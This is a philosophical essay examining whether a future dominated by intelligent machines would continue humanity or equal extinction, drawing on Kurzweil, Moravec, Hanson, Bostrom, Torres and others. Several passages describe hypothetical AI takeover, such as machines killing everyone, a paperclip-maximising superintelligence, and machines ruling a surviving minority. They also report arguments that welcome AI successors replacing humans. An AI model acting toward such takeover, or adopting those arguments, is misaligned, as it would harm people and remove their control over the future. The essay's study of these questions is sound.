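# Would a Future of Intelligent Machines Be a Future for Humanity, or the Same as Extinction?

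## What the question asks

Writers on the long-term future disagree about what would be left of humanity if another kind of intelligence took our place. That intelligence might run on computers, in copies of human brains, or in something nobody has built yet. Some people think a universe full of such minds would continue the human story even if no humans remained. Others think it would be the same as extinction for us, and that it would hardly matter whether machines or an exploding star had caused it.

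In *The Intelligent Universe*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) took the hopeful view and extended it to the whole universe. He described most of the universe as "dumb matter" that follows fairly simple mechanical processes, and he expected intelligence to spread through it and take charge of it. This would be "specifically human intelligence, but not necessarily biological human intelligence". His case rested on growth rates. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, a figure that stays more or less fixed while the capacity of computers grows exponentially. He expected computers to overtake brains in raw capacity in the 2020s. He also expected engineers to work out how the brain operates and build machines on the same principles, which could then pass on what they knew by copying it. Eventually, he thought, perhaps one part in a trillion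 of all intelligence would be biological.

Kurzweil gave dates for this. He expected intelligence to saturate the solar system in the 22nd century and the whole universe within 300 years. The second figure depends on some shortcut around the speed of light, which he called a conjecture. Without one, 300 years of travel covers at most 300 light years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. Even if the timetable is wrong by millions of years, the question here is still whether that intelligence would be "human". Kurzweil used the word because the machines would borrow the brain's design and draw on the knowledge of human civilisation. He called the intelligence filling the universe "our intelligence", though he left open whether it would be many beings, one being, or all of us merged.

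A version that needs no human ingredient appeared online in 2017. In *What "The Message" Was For Me*, a writer with the user name alexbeyman reasoned by analogy with biological evolution. Just as simple chemicals that copied themselves eventually gave rise to intelligent animals, the writer argued, humans will eventually build machines that copy themselves, and those machines will evolve intelligence. They will spread wherever spaceflight can take them and convert all the matter they can reach into material for computing. (In a further step, which is pure speculation, whole universes link up like neurons.) If such machines prove impossible, the writer expected colonies of biological creatures to fill space instead, so that "self replicating intelligent matter" spreads in either case. The writer also thought it would not matter if humans died out first, comparing us to a sperm that fails to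 reach the egg, with plenty more behind it.

When the essay reappeared on a discussion forum, one reader pointed out that an engineer could build machines that copy themselves faithfully and so would not evolve. The author replied that radiation might disable the safeguard, or that somebody might introduce mutations on purpose. Another reader was willing to give way to something better but doubted that anything better would come. This reader thought the likeliest outcome, or at least a very plausible one, was that an unconscious machine would wipe us out and cover the universe in smiley faces until the energy ran out. The author agreed that this was fair, but observed that our own most distant ancestor had also been a mindless copier and that evolution had continued from there.

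The author and the reader disagreed less than it seems. The author had already told the reader that the successors should be conscious and should lack none of our capacities, and the reader broadly agreed that replacement on those terms could be acceptable. They differed in what they predicted would happen. Kurzweil gave reasons to doubt the separate consolation that other civilisations might exist. He argued that any civilisation far ahead of ours would have filled its region of space with visible engineering. Astronomers see no such thing, so probably nobody is out there. If he is right, and humans die out before building any successors, the universe may be left without intelligence.

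People who fund AI research also disagree about this question. According to a press report quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

### The argument behind the comparison

A flat rejection of all this goes further than the worried forum reader did. It is the view that a future belonging to non-human intelligent matter, even a flourishing machine civilisation, would be no better for humanity than destruction by a supernova. We can call this view the supernova claim. Intelligent matter means matter organised so that it thinks and acts, whether in brains, computers or something else. The comparison assumes a supernova that destroys everything, though a real one near the solar system might not.

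As an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Human civilisation continues only if what comes later stands in the right relation to us.
2. Non-human intelligent matter that took over would not stand in that relation.
3. A future in which nothing stands in that relation holds no more for humanity than a supernova.

In this argument, "taking over" means gaining control of the future against human wishes or without human consent, whether or not everyone dies. The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 explains why someone would believe premise 3. On this view, if civilisation has stopped, whatever happens next happens to somebody else.

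The argument depends on a relation that is left unspecified. If the relation is membership of the species *Homo sapiens*, premise 2 is trivially true, since machines are not *Homo sapiens*, but premise 3 becomes hard to accept. Our distant descendants might belong to a different species, and few people would call their lives as empty for us as an explosion. If the relation is merely that the later beings owe their existence to us, premise 3 is more plausible, because a future with no trace of human influence sounds like one that has nothing to do with us. But premise 2 is then false of any machine that humans built, including the one with the smiley faces. A defender of the supernova claim needs a relation demanding enough to exclude machines and important enough that nothing else could make up for its absence. The usual candidates are birth, upbringing, memory and inherited culture.

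In *The End of Time*, Woodward (2012) reconstructs a fable that the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard told in several essays of the 1980s and 1990s. In roughly five billion years, the sun will exhaust its fuel and burn the Earth, and in the fable all of modern technology is preparation for leaving before then. Whatever leaves will have changed so much that we can't assume it will be human, or even alive in any sense we now understand. The hero of the fable is therefore complex matter, which holds itself together by drawing energy from outside. The human brain has this role only because it is the most complex matter we know of.

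Lyotard did not believe the fable, and Woodward reads it as the daydream of a technological and economic system that puts efficiency above everything. Lyotard feared losing whatever makes thought and art possible, which he located in sexual difference, suffering and childhood. He left open what artificial bodies could do, and insisted only on what they would have to be capable of for the escape to preserve what it was meant to save. The fable bears directly on premise 3 because something escapes the dying star, but we can still ask whether anybody has been rescued.

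### Three questions inside "equivalent"

To call a machine future equivalent to a supernova is to answer three questions at once.

One question is about identity, and asks whether humanity would continue in its successors as a nation continues through new generations. A successor here is any intelligent being or population that comes after humans and holds the place they held, a definition that leaves this question open.

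Another question is whether it is good that the successors exist, which is separate from whether they are us. If we learned that creatures in a distant galaxy, with no connection to Earth, led long and happy lives, it would be odd to conclude that their lives were worth nothing because they were not us. Conversely, copies of human minds that lived in permanent torment might well be us, but it would be better if they did not exist.

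The remaining question is whether what comes after matters, or should matter, to people now alive. Someone may grant that the happy creatures in the distant galaxy are a good thing without caring about them. But a person who has spent forty years on a book and wants it read may care a great deal whether the machines of the year 3000 can read it, even without thinking those machines are human.

Premises 1 and 2 concern only identity. If both are true, the successors do not continue human civilisation, but it remains open whether their existence is good or should concern anyone living. Premise 3 moves directly from identity to value and concern. This step looks smaller than it is because "for humanity" can mean "as part of humanity's history", "of any value that humans should recognise" or "of any interest to the humans who are here now". The supernova claim is much easier to defend in the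 first sense than in the other two.

Sorting the opening disagreement this way shows that the participants were mostly discussing different subjects. Kurzweil was making a claim about identity and assumed that the outcome would be valuable. The essay on the message was about value, and identity mattered so little to its argument that even aliens would be acceptable successors. The forum reader agreed with the essay's standard of value but doubted that the machines would meet it.

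### Going extinct and being extinct

Much of the vocabulary philosophers use to discuss human extinction comes from Émile P. Torres, who distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the lasting state in which there are no humans. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but be untroubled by the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both.

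Views on the badness of extinction fall into three families. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of any suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold such a view also think it would be terribly wrong to kill everyone to bring that about.

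The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the larger war also prevents all later generations from existing. An equivalence theorist counts the suffering and the lives cut short among the last one per cent exactly as among the others, and does not count the absence of later generations as a further harm.

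Torres uses "equivalence" to equate the badness of extinction with the badness of the process of going extinct. This is unrelated to the equivalence in the supernova claim and does not concern machines. The word "extinct" can also mislead when there are successors, because it usually suggests that nobody is left. Torres, in an article for Salon (2023), therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Parfit's larger war would cause final extinction. The supernova claim concerns cases that are at most terminal, and it holds that the difference is worth nothing to us.

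### Seven cases

Claims about "a machine future" are hard to assess because the phrase covers very different futures. The seven described below differ in ways that matter to the arguments about relation, value and interest.

| Case | What happens to people | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The supernova | Everyone dies | Nothing that thinks |
| Unfeeling machines | Machines kill everyone | Machines that plan and build across the universe and experience nothing |
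| Strangers | Machines kill everyone | Conscious machines whose aims have no connection with ours |
| Heirs | People choose to have no children, and the last of them die of old age | Conscious machines that people taught, which keep human works |
| Uploads | Biological humans come to an end after computers have copied their minds | The copies, thinking and remembering as the originals did |
| Slow change | Nobody dies before their time; each generation alters the next a little | Descendants 100,000 years on, very unlike us |
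| A surviving minority | Some people live on | Those people, and machines that decide everything |

If the supernova, the unfeeling machines and the strangers all kill equally quickly and with equal pain, an equivalence theorist has to call them equally bad. This verdict is close to the supernova claim, but the theorist reaches it by giving no weight to the state of the world afterwards, whatever the machines are like. The two views differ over the heirs. If everyone chose freely and nobody died early, an equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in what happened, whereas under the supernova claim, taken literally, the heirs' future is as empty for humanity as the explosion.

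A further-loss theorist cannot rank the cases without saying what the further loss consists of. If it is the happiness of future generations, strangers who enjoyed their lives could make up for some of it, even after a massacre. If it is human art, science and memory, heirs may preserve a great deal, but strangers would not help. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime conceivable, but he was not considering a case in which the childless left heirs. Pro-extinctionists can reach a ranking that nobody else would. If they favor extinction because it ends suffering, unfeeling machines are a safer outcome than strangers who can suffer, since the strangers might bring suffering back.

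Some people expect the machines to be unfeeling. *Losing the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, offers as a top guess that a superintelligent machine could reshape the universe without being conscious, much as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling pleasure or pain. But Deep Blue only played chess, and nobody has settled whether a mind able to plan across every domain could lack conscious experience. The case is useful either way, because it differs from the supernova only in that intelligent activity continues afterwards. Anyone who thinks it better than the supernova must therefore believe that such activity is worth having even when nobody is there to enjoy it.

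Most people will probably find the heirs far preferable to the strangers, but the two cases differ in three respects. Unlike the heirs, the strangers killed us, do not share our aims, and were not taught by us. A strong preference for the heirs may therefore be only an objection to murder. To find out whether teaching and shared aims matter by themselves, we have to change the cases and imagine strangers who arrive on an Earth that people have peacefully left empty, or heirs who learned all of Shakespeare from us but killed us by poisoning the water supply. If the peaceful strangers still seem to leave us with nothing and the murderous heirs with something, then our relationship to whoever replaces us matters apart from the killing.

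Biological descent and similarity of mind usually go together, but uploads and slow change separate them. An upload has a particular person's memories and character but no biological tie to anyone. The people at the far end of slow change descend from us through an unbroken line of parents, about 4,000 generations if each lasts 25 years, but may share none of our memories, tastes or projects. Someone who thinks biology is what matters should therefore be comfortable with slow change and troubled by uploads, while someone who thinks minds are what matter should feel the reverse. Many people are uneasy about both, or about neither, which suggests that they are using some standard they have not yet put into words.

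In the surviving minority case, machines take over but humanity does not go extinct. Nobody need have died, and the people who remain are as human as we are. Premise 3 concerns futures in which nothing stands in the right relation to us, so it does not apply. Yet the future in this case belongs to the machines, and some who are drawn to the supernova claim will want it to cover this case too. They would then have to say that people who live, raise children and decide nothing important have stopped carrying on human civilisation. That would be a strange thing to say about the many generations of peasants, serfs and slaves who had no say in how they were ruled.

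## Who counts as humanity, and when it is extinct

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed it. The statement did not specify whose extinction it meant, so people could sign it without agreeing on what "humanity" includes. Most readers probably assumed it meant our own species. In the Salon article mentioned earlier, Torres argued that some prominent signatories count any suitable successors as "humanity", so on their view *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction. Torres inferred this from the ideas these people hold or draw on, chiefly transhumanism (the project of using technology to make people into something better than human) and longtermism (which gives great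 moral weight to the far future). Torres also granted that not every signatory thinks this way, and it is hard to know how many do.

### Three definitions of humanity

The simplest definition is biological. Humanity is *Homo sapiens*, and it goes extinct when its last member dies. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks a random person would give roughly this definition if asked. The EA Forum's *Human extinction* entry gives the same definition. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

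Several philosophers close to that movement use a wider definition. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", even if they belong to another species or are not biological. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so this definition counts our descendants as human only if they matter at least about as much as we do.

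Toby Ord, another philosopher in this group, extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, meaning beings who can respond to moral reasons. Greaves and MacAskill's test is instead how much a being matters morally. A machine that weighed moral reasons carefully but felt nothing might pass Ord's test and fail theirs.

All these writers state their definitions, but what they conclude about "human extinction" can mislead people who hear the conclusions without the definitions.

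### How everyone could die without human extinction

Torres has a minimal definition of extinction that works with any definition of humanity. Human extinction has occurred if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at some time T1, but none at some later time T2. A token is an individual instance of a type, as each dodo was a token of the dodo. Now suppose that people build a superintelligent machine and it kills every one of them. Combining the minimal definition with Bostrom's gives a surprising result:

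1. Any intelligent life that originated on Earth is a token of humanity.
2. The machine is an intelligent form of life, and it originated on Earth.
3. The machine is therefore a token of humanity.
4. The machine is still running at T2, after the last person has died.
5. At least one token of humanity therefore exists at T2, so human extinction has not occurred.

Denying that a machine is alive would block step 2, but this is awkward for anyone who chose the wide definition in order to include digital minds.

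This result damages Bostrom's position less than it seems to, because he worries about more than extinction. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes extinction from existential disaster, which either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for "future desirable development". A machine that killed everyone and then covered the galaxy in paperclips would presumably be an existential disaster. But on his definitions the machine's existence guarantees that humanity survives, so the question becomes whether the machine's future is desirable. If that future were good enough, the killing would be neither human extinction nor an existential disaster, though Bostrom's terms still allow anyone to condemn it as the murder of eight billion people.

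Greaves and MacAskill's definition makes the result harder to reach. The machine would need a moral status comparable to ours and would have to count as our descendant, and whether it would count is a separate question. If it met both conditions, humanity would again have survived even though every member of our species had been killed. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the killing of everyone.

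The minimal definition also does not require extinction to be permanent. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, mention that advanced synthetic biology might make it possible to recreate a viable human population after the species had died out. If machines did this a thousand years after the last human died, humanity would have gone extinct under the minimal definition, but this would not be terminal extinction because the species came back.

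### Successors that lack something essential

For Torres, even a machine that kills us is a successor, so the extinction it causes is terminal but not final. But many people who would welcome successors would not welcome just any successors, and Torres's term for what they fear is normative extinction. This happens when humans have successors that lack some attribute they ought to have. (Torres counts at least six types of extinction in all, but only these three matter here.)

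Consciousness is the usual example. Torres describes a world exactly like ours, full of people who do experiments, write poetry and go to bars, except that none of them experiences anything. Anyone who thinks nothing has value without consciousness will regard that world as worthless. On this view, replacing ourselves with such beings would be no better than leaving no successors. Most people would also say that the paperclip machine causes normative extinction, because its successor civilisation does nothing except make paperclips.

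Whether normative extinction has occurred depends on which traits someone considers essential. Two observers could agree on every fact about a machine civilisation and still disagree about whether it had occurred, because one thinks successors must be able to love and the other requires only that they can reason. A devout person might say it had occurred if our successors were happy but didn't believe in God. The concept is therefore useful for describing what people fear, but not for deciding whether they are right to fear it.

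Palaeontologists call a species pseudoextinct when it has disappeared by evolving into another, so that its members are gone but their descendants live on. The dinosaur species from which birds evolved are pseudoextinct, while *Triceratops*, which left no living descendants, is extinct in the ordinary sense. If a population changes steadily and never splits, the end of a species is little more than a change of name, because no generation differs much from its parents and scientists must choose a point in the fossil record at which to start using the new name.

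Bostrom makes the same contrast when he lists two ways our species could go extinct. It could turn into something different enough that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*, or it could die out "without any meaningful replacement or continuation". Pseudoextinction is a good model for slow biological change but a poor one for machines. Birds are a continuation of the dinosaurs because they descend from them through an unbroken line of parents and offspring, and no such line connects humans to machines.

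### The definitions applied to the seven cases

Finneron-Burns uses a stricter definition of humanity's survival than the biological one. She argues that humanity can end even if *Homo sapiens* survives, and she gives three thought experiments in which she thinks this happens. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, which ends language, art and science. In the third, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

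Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. The cases above might suggest that certain abilities and achievements are enough, whatever kind of being has them. She considers this view but rejects its implication that uploaded minds or conscious AI could carry on humanity without any people.

The table applies four definitions of humanity and Torres's types of extinction to the seven cases. It assumes that people on Earth built all the machines and that a being with no experiences has a lower moral status than ours.

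| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Type of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supernova | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Terminal and final |
| Unfeeling machines | Extinct | Survives | Extinct | Extinct | Terminal, and normative if successors must be conscious |
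| Strangers | Extinct | Survives | Survives if they are descendants | Extinct | Terminal, and normative if successors must share our aims |
| Heirs | Extinct | Survives | Survives if they are descendants | Extinct | Terminal |
| Uploads | Extinct | Survives | Survives if they are descendants | Extinct | Terminal |
| Slow change | Extinct once they are a new species | Survives | Survives | Unclear | Terminal once they are a new species |
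| A surviving minority | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives only if they flourish | None |

The definitions all give the same answer only for the supernova, and their answers differ for every future that contains machines or distant descendants, which are the futures we wanted to know about.

Bostrom's definition has its strangest results for the unfeeling machines and the strangers, which both count as humanity because of where they came from. If the strangers had the same minds and plans but had travelled here from another star, humanity would be extinct under this definition. If crows evolved an intelligence like ours ten million years after the last human died, humanity would have returned, although the crows would know nothing about us. It is hard to see why being born on the same planet should matter so much. Bostrom's definition is better suited to its original purpose of marking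 out a broad class of futures worth protecting than to determining whether anyone in those futures is one of us.

The biological definition is also hard to apply to slow change. In that case, nobody dies early and every child resembles its parents, yet the species goes extinct at some point in the 100,000 years, with no event to mark the date. Finneron-Burns's definition is unclear here. She uses "humans" to mean *Homo sapiens*, but only because every other species of *Homo* has died out, and our descendants might belong to a new species.

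Uploads raise a different problem for any definition that requires a human body. People who upload themselves presumably expect to wake up inside the computer. They might be wrong, but "planning the extinction of humanity" would be a strange description of what they intend.

Finneron-Burns's definition differs most from ordinary speech in the case of the surviving minority. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then people who survive under machine rule but live badly are no longer humanity. She notes that Bostrom also counts a small population living in misery as an existential catastrophe. That shows he thinks such a future would be terrible, but not that he thinks humanity would be over. We can say that humanity is in a dreadful state, which it could be only if it still existed. Finneron-Burns allows for this when she asks whether flourishing makes humanity what it is or only gives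 it value. The second answer seems better because it lets us say everything she wants to say about how bad these futures are without implying that the people in them are extinct.

### What risk researchers do about it

People who study catastrophic risks need to define human extinction before they can count or compare anything, but some have set the problem aside. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed 29 directions for technical research that might reduce the risk of AI causing human extinction. They focused on extinction, rather than on catastrophes in general, because they thought it would be easier to agree about. But they left out the debate over "What constitutes a human?", including whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computers still ran emulations of human minds. They suspected that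 the answer would make little difference to most approaches to safety at the time, though they thought it could become important later.

The definition of humanity probably doesn't matter for most of the surveyed work. An engineer who learns how to shut down a dangerous system helps both people who want the species to last and people who hope to be uploaded one day. The definition starts to matter when a project helps one group and harms the other. A programme to replace biological people with emulations might look like a rescue under one definition and, under another, like the catastrophe that safety research was supposed to prevent.

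Baum and colleagues defined "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the current human population, including one led by robots that humans or their descendants had built. They wanted to chart the paths that civilisation might take over millions or billions of years, and they expected our descendants to become a different species over such periods even without engineering. They explained that this definition would save them from constantly asking whether the civilisation was still in some sense human.

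The paper's definition of human civilisation avoids the question of whether our engineered successors count as humanity, but the question returns in its discussion of catastrophes. That discussion includes runaway artificial intelligence among the risks of human extinction, and treats extinction as the simplest path to chart because population, economic production and quality of life all fall to zero. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation across the galaxy, the line on the chart would drop to zero by this account of extinction, but keep rising by the paper's definition of human civilisation, because engineered beings that trace back to us would be running things. A footnote allows for a possible exception, in which automated technology maintains economic production without human upkeep. But the footnote treats this as production left running after civilisation has ended,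 whereas under the definition the AI's expansion would be human civilisation's greatest period of growth.

A recent paper handles this more carefully. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine the ways in which AI could bring about a permanent catastrophe and the safeguards that would have to fail first. They use the biological definition, so extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Even a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. They then define an existential catastrophe, E, as the occurrence of at least one of three outcomes:

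E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

Here E_bio is biological extinction, E_civ is the permanent loss of the capacity for a viable human civilisation, and E_agency is the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Under most definitions the surviving minority is not extinct, but it falls under E_agency if its loss of control is permanent and serious enough.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that E_bio belongs on this list only because they assume that the end of the species would also end humanity's prospects. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. The case of the heirs, who keep human works after the last people have died of old age, satisfies E_civ and E_agency as well as E_bio, since a world without humans contains no human civilisation and no human influence. It would therefore still be classified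 as a catastrophe if E_bio were removed from the list, so all three outcomes would need new definitions that allow for successors.

The choice of definition can change a forecast even when expectations about the future stay the same. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 10 per cent chance that no biological humans will be alive in 2200, and that in four out of five of those futures, conscious machines of comparable moral status will have descended from us. The first forecaster uses the biological definition and reports a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, while the second uses Greaves and MacAskill's definition and reports 2 per cent. Readers who saw only these figures would probably think the second forecaster was more optimistic.

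### Is this only a quarrel over words?

The whole dispute may be only about words. Astronomers argued about whether Pluto is a planet, but the answer made no difference to Pluto itself. If so, we could say "extinct in the biological sense" or "extinct in the wide sense" as needed, and drop the dispute.

We can test whether a disagreement is only about words by forbidding the disputed words and seeing whether it disappears. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, describes two people who agree that we must avoid human extinction. One wants to preserve our species, while the other is indifferent to its survival, or even hopes that something superior will replace it. Without the words "humanity" and "extinction", the first would say that *Homo sapiens* should continue, and the second would say that intelligent beings of some suitable kind should continue. If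 somebody then proposed that people stop having children and leave the Earth to conscious machines, the first would campaign against the proposal and the second might campaign for it. Their disagreement is therefore real, and they seemed to agree only because they used the same words with different meanings.

Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains the terms. That is a little strong, since we usually know what people mean by it, but explaining the terms is a good idea when the speaker has views about successors.

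Even so, clarifying the words cannot tell us which of the two people to support, because the definition a person uses does not determine what that person wants. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer the extinction of the human race, in the ordinary sense of "extinction", and devote its resources to artificial creatures with better lives. Bostrom uses a wide definition and thinks that some transformations of our species might be very desirable. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as requiring human bodies and wants to preserve human beings. Someone could also hold a fourth view, that machines would count as humanity but we should never build them.

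Labels can still influence people who have not thought about the definitions. Torres classifies those who would let posthumans replace *Homo sapiens* as pro-extinctionists, which is accurate under the biological definition. But the word suggests mass death, and a reader who recoils from it may be objecting to something that is not part of the heirs' story. The wide definition can mislead in the opposite direction. If a company promised to protect humanity from extinction, and by "humanity" meant "Earth-originating intelligent life", it could keep its promise even if every human died.

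Finneron-Burns comes closest to deriving the supernova claim from a definition. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. If her definition were the only support for this, an opponent could accept it and reply that something just as good as humanity had taken its place. She recognizes this problem and says that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition must still explain why they are important. Her explanation is that we feel a kinship with our own kind, and that it matters to us that humans are the ones who think, create and flourish. This is a claim about what we have reason to care about, and its strength would not change if we called the machines "humanity" too.

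## Whether machines we make would be our descendants

We could not use Greaves and MacAskill's definition to decide whether humanity survives in the heirs, the strangers or the uploads, because that depends on whether they are our descendants. Many people who look forward to intelligent machines say the machines will be our children. If they are right, premise 2 of the supernova claim is doubtful, since a people usually carries on by having children.

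The phrase "mind children" comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that our "artificial progeny" would push the human race aside, but he denied that this would be oblivion. He reasoned that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture is stored outside our genes in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture has changed much faster than genes, especially since the invention of printing, but so far it has needed people to keep it going. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, build and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without any human genes. He compared the machines of his own day to newborns that needed parental care.

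In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Most of the article is about how he expected people to turn themselves into machines by replacing worn-out parts of their bodies and brains, which is why he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". But he also imagined engineers designing mind-children who would think a million times faster than we do. He used the word "children" for both, although a woman who replaces her brain piece by piece hopes to remain the same person, while a machine designed in a laboratory was never anybody before. Minsky also wrote that it is our job to make sure the long work of evolution does not end in "meaningless waste", a warning he would not have needed if being our children guaranteed a good result.

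The economist Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that anyone who instinctively wants to fight them is making an evolutionary mistake. He redefines genes as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. Most human "genes" in this sense, he says, have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs will carry our genes because we are now giving them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they build.

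The definition is circular because we have to know who your descendants are before we can identify your genes. Hanson could fix this by defining your genes as whatever codes for your own behaviour, without mentioning descendants. But then anyone who learns from you would carry your genes, and a student who picks up a joke from your book would, to that extent, be your descendant.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how culture spreads and evolves), makes a related objection. Humans carry many separate lines of inheritance, and machines would continue some of our memes, or units of culture, but not our DNA. The post asks which lineage Hanson means. If it is DNA, the machines are competitors, and hostility to them is not a mistake in evolutionary terms. This seems right, and Hanson's own analogy doesn't help him. He imagines somebody who wants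 to stop people leaving Earth in case their descendants come to dominate, and points out that both the settlers and those who stay would be descendants of people now on Earth. But the settlers would continue both our DNA and our culture, while the machines would continue only our culture, and the dispute is about whether that is enough.

### Four relations

Calling a machine our child can mean that we caused it to exist, that we made it to resemble us, that we brought it up, or that it inherited our culture. Moravec combined several of these meanings in the sequel to *Mind Children*. According to the publisher's blurb on AbeBooks, he wrote that we can think of intelligent machines as "children of our minds" because they will come from us, acquire our abilities and want what we want. In most families, all four are true of each child, so we rarely have to ask which one matters.

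Causing something to exist isn't enough to make it our descendant, since that would also count the paperclip machine and landfill. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggest in *Human Extinction and AI* that a superintelligence that replaced everyone could be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it and it would incorporate much of what humans have been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have descendants, some good and some bad. Because Cain was Adam's son before the murder and remained so afterwards, the comparison shows that murder doesn't cancel descent, but not that the machine would be our descendant in the first place.

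We also don't need to have caused someone to exist for them to be our descendant. Adoptive parents did not cause their child to exist, but other humans did, so ordinary adoption cannot show that humanity as a whole could have a descendant it did not cause. For that we need a case like infants from another star who arrive on Earth and grow up in human families. If humans then died out and these children kept our schools, songs and arguments going, it would be odd to say that they had less to do with us than the paperclip machine does.

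Lavazza and Vilaça rely mainly on resemblance. They propose that if extinction approached slowly enough, we could build humanoid robots that imitated our salient characteristics, and so preserve some of the value that humans have. But if the people of a dying town filled it with robots that looked and talked like them, visitors might find the place uncannily lifelike, and it would still be empty of people. We might say something different if the robots also had the people's memories and character, but that would be uploading. Resemblance isn't necessary for being someone's child either, since plenty of children, adopted or not, turn out nothing like their parents.

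Upbringing seems a more promising reason to call machines our descendants, but people bring up dogs too, and nobody thinks that dogs would carry on humanity if we died out. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec imagined people training robots by saying "good!" and "bad!" to them, much as one trains circus animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted by a commenter under a repost of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), compares AI systems to dogs because people breed dogs to be friendly and decide which of them reproduce. He argues that as long as humans decide which AI systems to develop and release, the systems are domesticated, and we should not expect them to be selfish. That may be a reason to fear AI less, but it doesn't show that AI would be our descendant.

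Moravec's plans for his robots also differed from most people's plans for their children. He expected human voters to keep even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", which engineers would design them to enjoy, while taxes on robot companies paid for the comfortable retirement of the human race. We would be horrified if parents arranged this for a daughter, because we expect children to grow up to run their own lives. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec did predict that machines would slowly develop purposes of their own, but he did not explain how the two predictions fit together.

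Some kinds of descent don't require upbringing by humans either. If a spaceship carried frozen human embryos to a distant planet and machines raised them there, no human would ever hold or teach the children. If the ship's library were lost on the way, they would also know nothing about Earth. They would still be *Homo sapiens*, and most of us would say that humanity had survived.

The embryos show that people can descend from us without inheriting our culture. Inheriting our culture is also not enough to make someone our descendant. A conqueror can take over a city's libraries, and even enjoy reading in them, without continuing the people who lived there. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad are a better example of inheritance, because they took up philosophy themselves instead of merely owning the books. They translated Aristotle into Arabic and argued about him, and some went on to do philosophy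 in his manner. Few of them had Greek ancestors, and they did not continue the Greeks as a people, but they did continue Greek philosophy.

Whether a machine could be our descendant depends on whether we mean descent in a biological line or in a tradition. The embryos would continue the biological line, and no machine would. A successor can continue a tradition without shared ancestry, but it has to take up the tradition and not just store it. Premise 1 of the supernova claim is about human civilisation, which seems much closer to a tradition than to a biological line, so we cannot rule machines out simply because nobody gave birth to them.

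Adoption is probably the best model for anyone who wants to count machines as our descendants. Adoptive parents have no biological tie to their child, but they bring the child up, pass on what they know, and decide to treat the child as their own. However, an adopted child already has human needs and a human capacity for love, so we cannot infer from adoption whether a successor could lack these and still be our descendant.

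### Would human descendants be any less strange?

People unmoved by talk of machines as our children often say that machines would be too different from us. Hanson's best-known reply is that our biological descendants will be very different too. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he draws a conclusion about our descendants from three assumptions. The last two steps below state what the comparison with AI requires.

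1. Human culture is very malleable.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at about the same rate as technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
4. Our biological descendants will therefore probably soon have values, beliefs and behaviour very different from ours.
5. We do not count it as extinction when descendants like these take our place.
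6. Strange values alone therefore cannot make it a catastrophe for AI successors to take our place.

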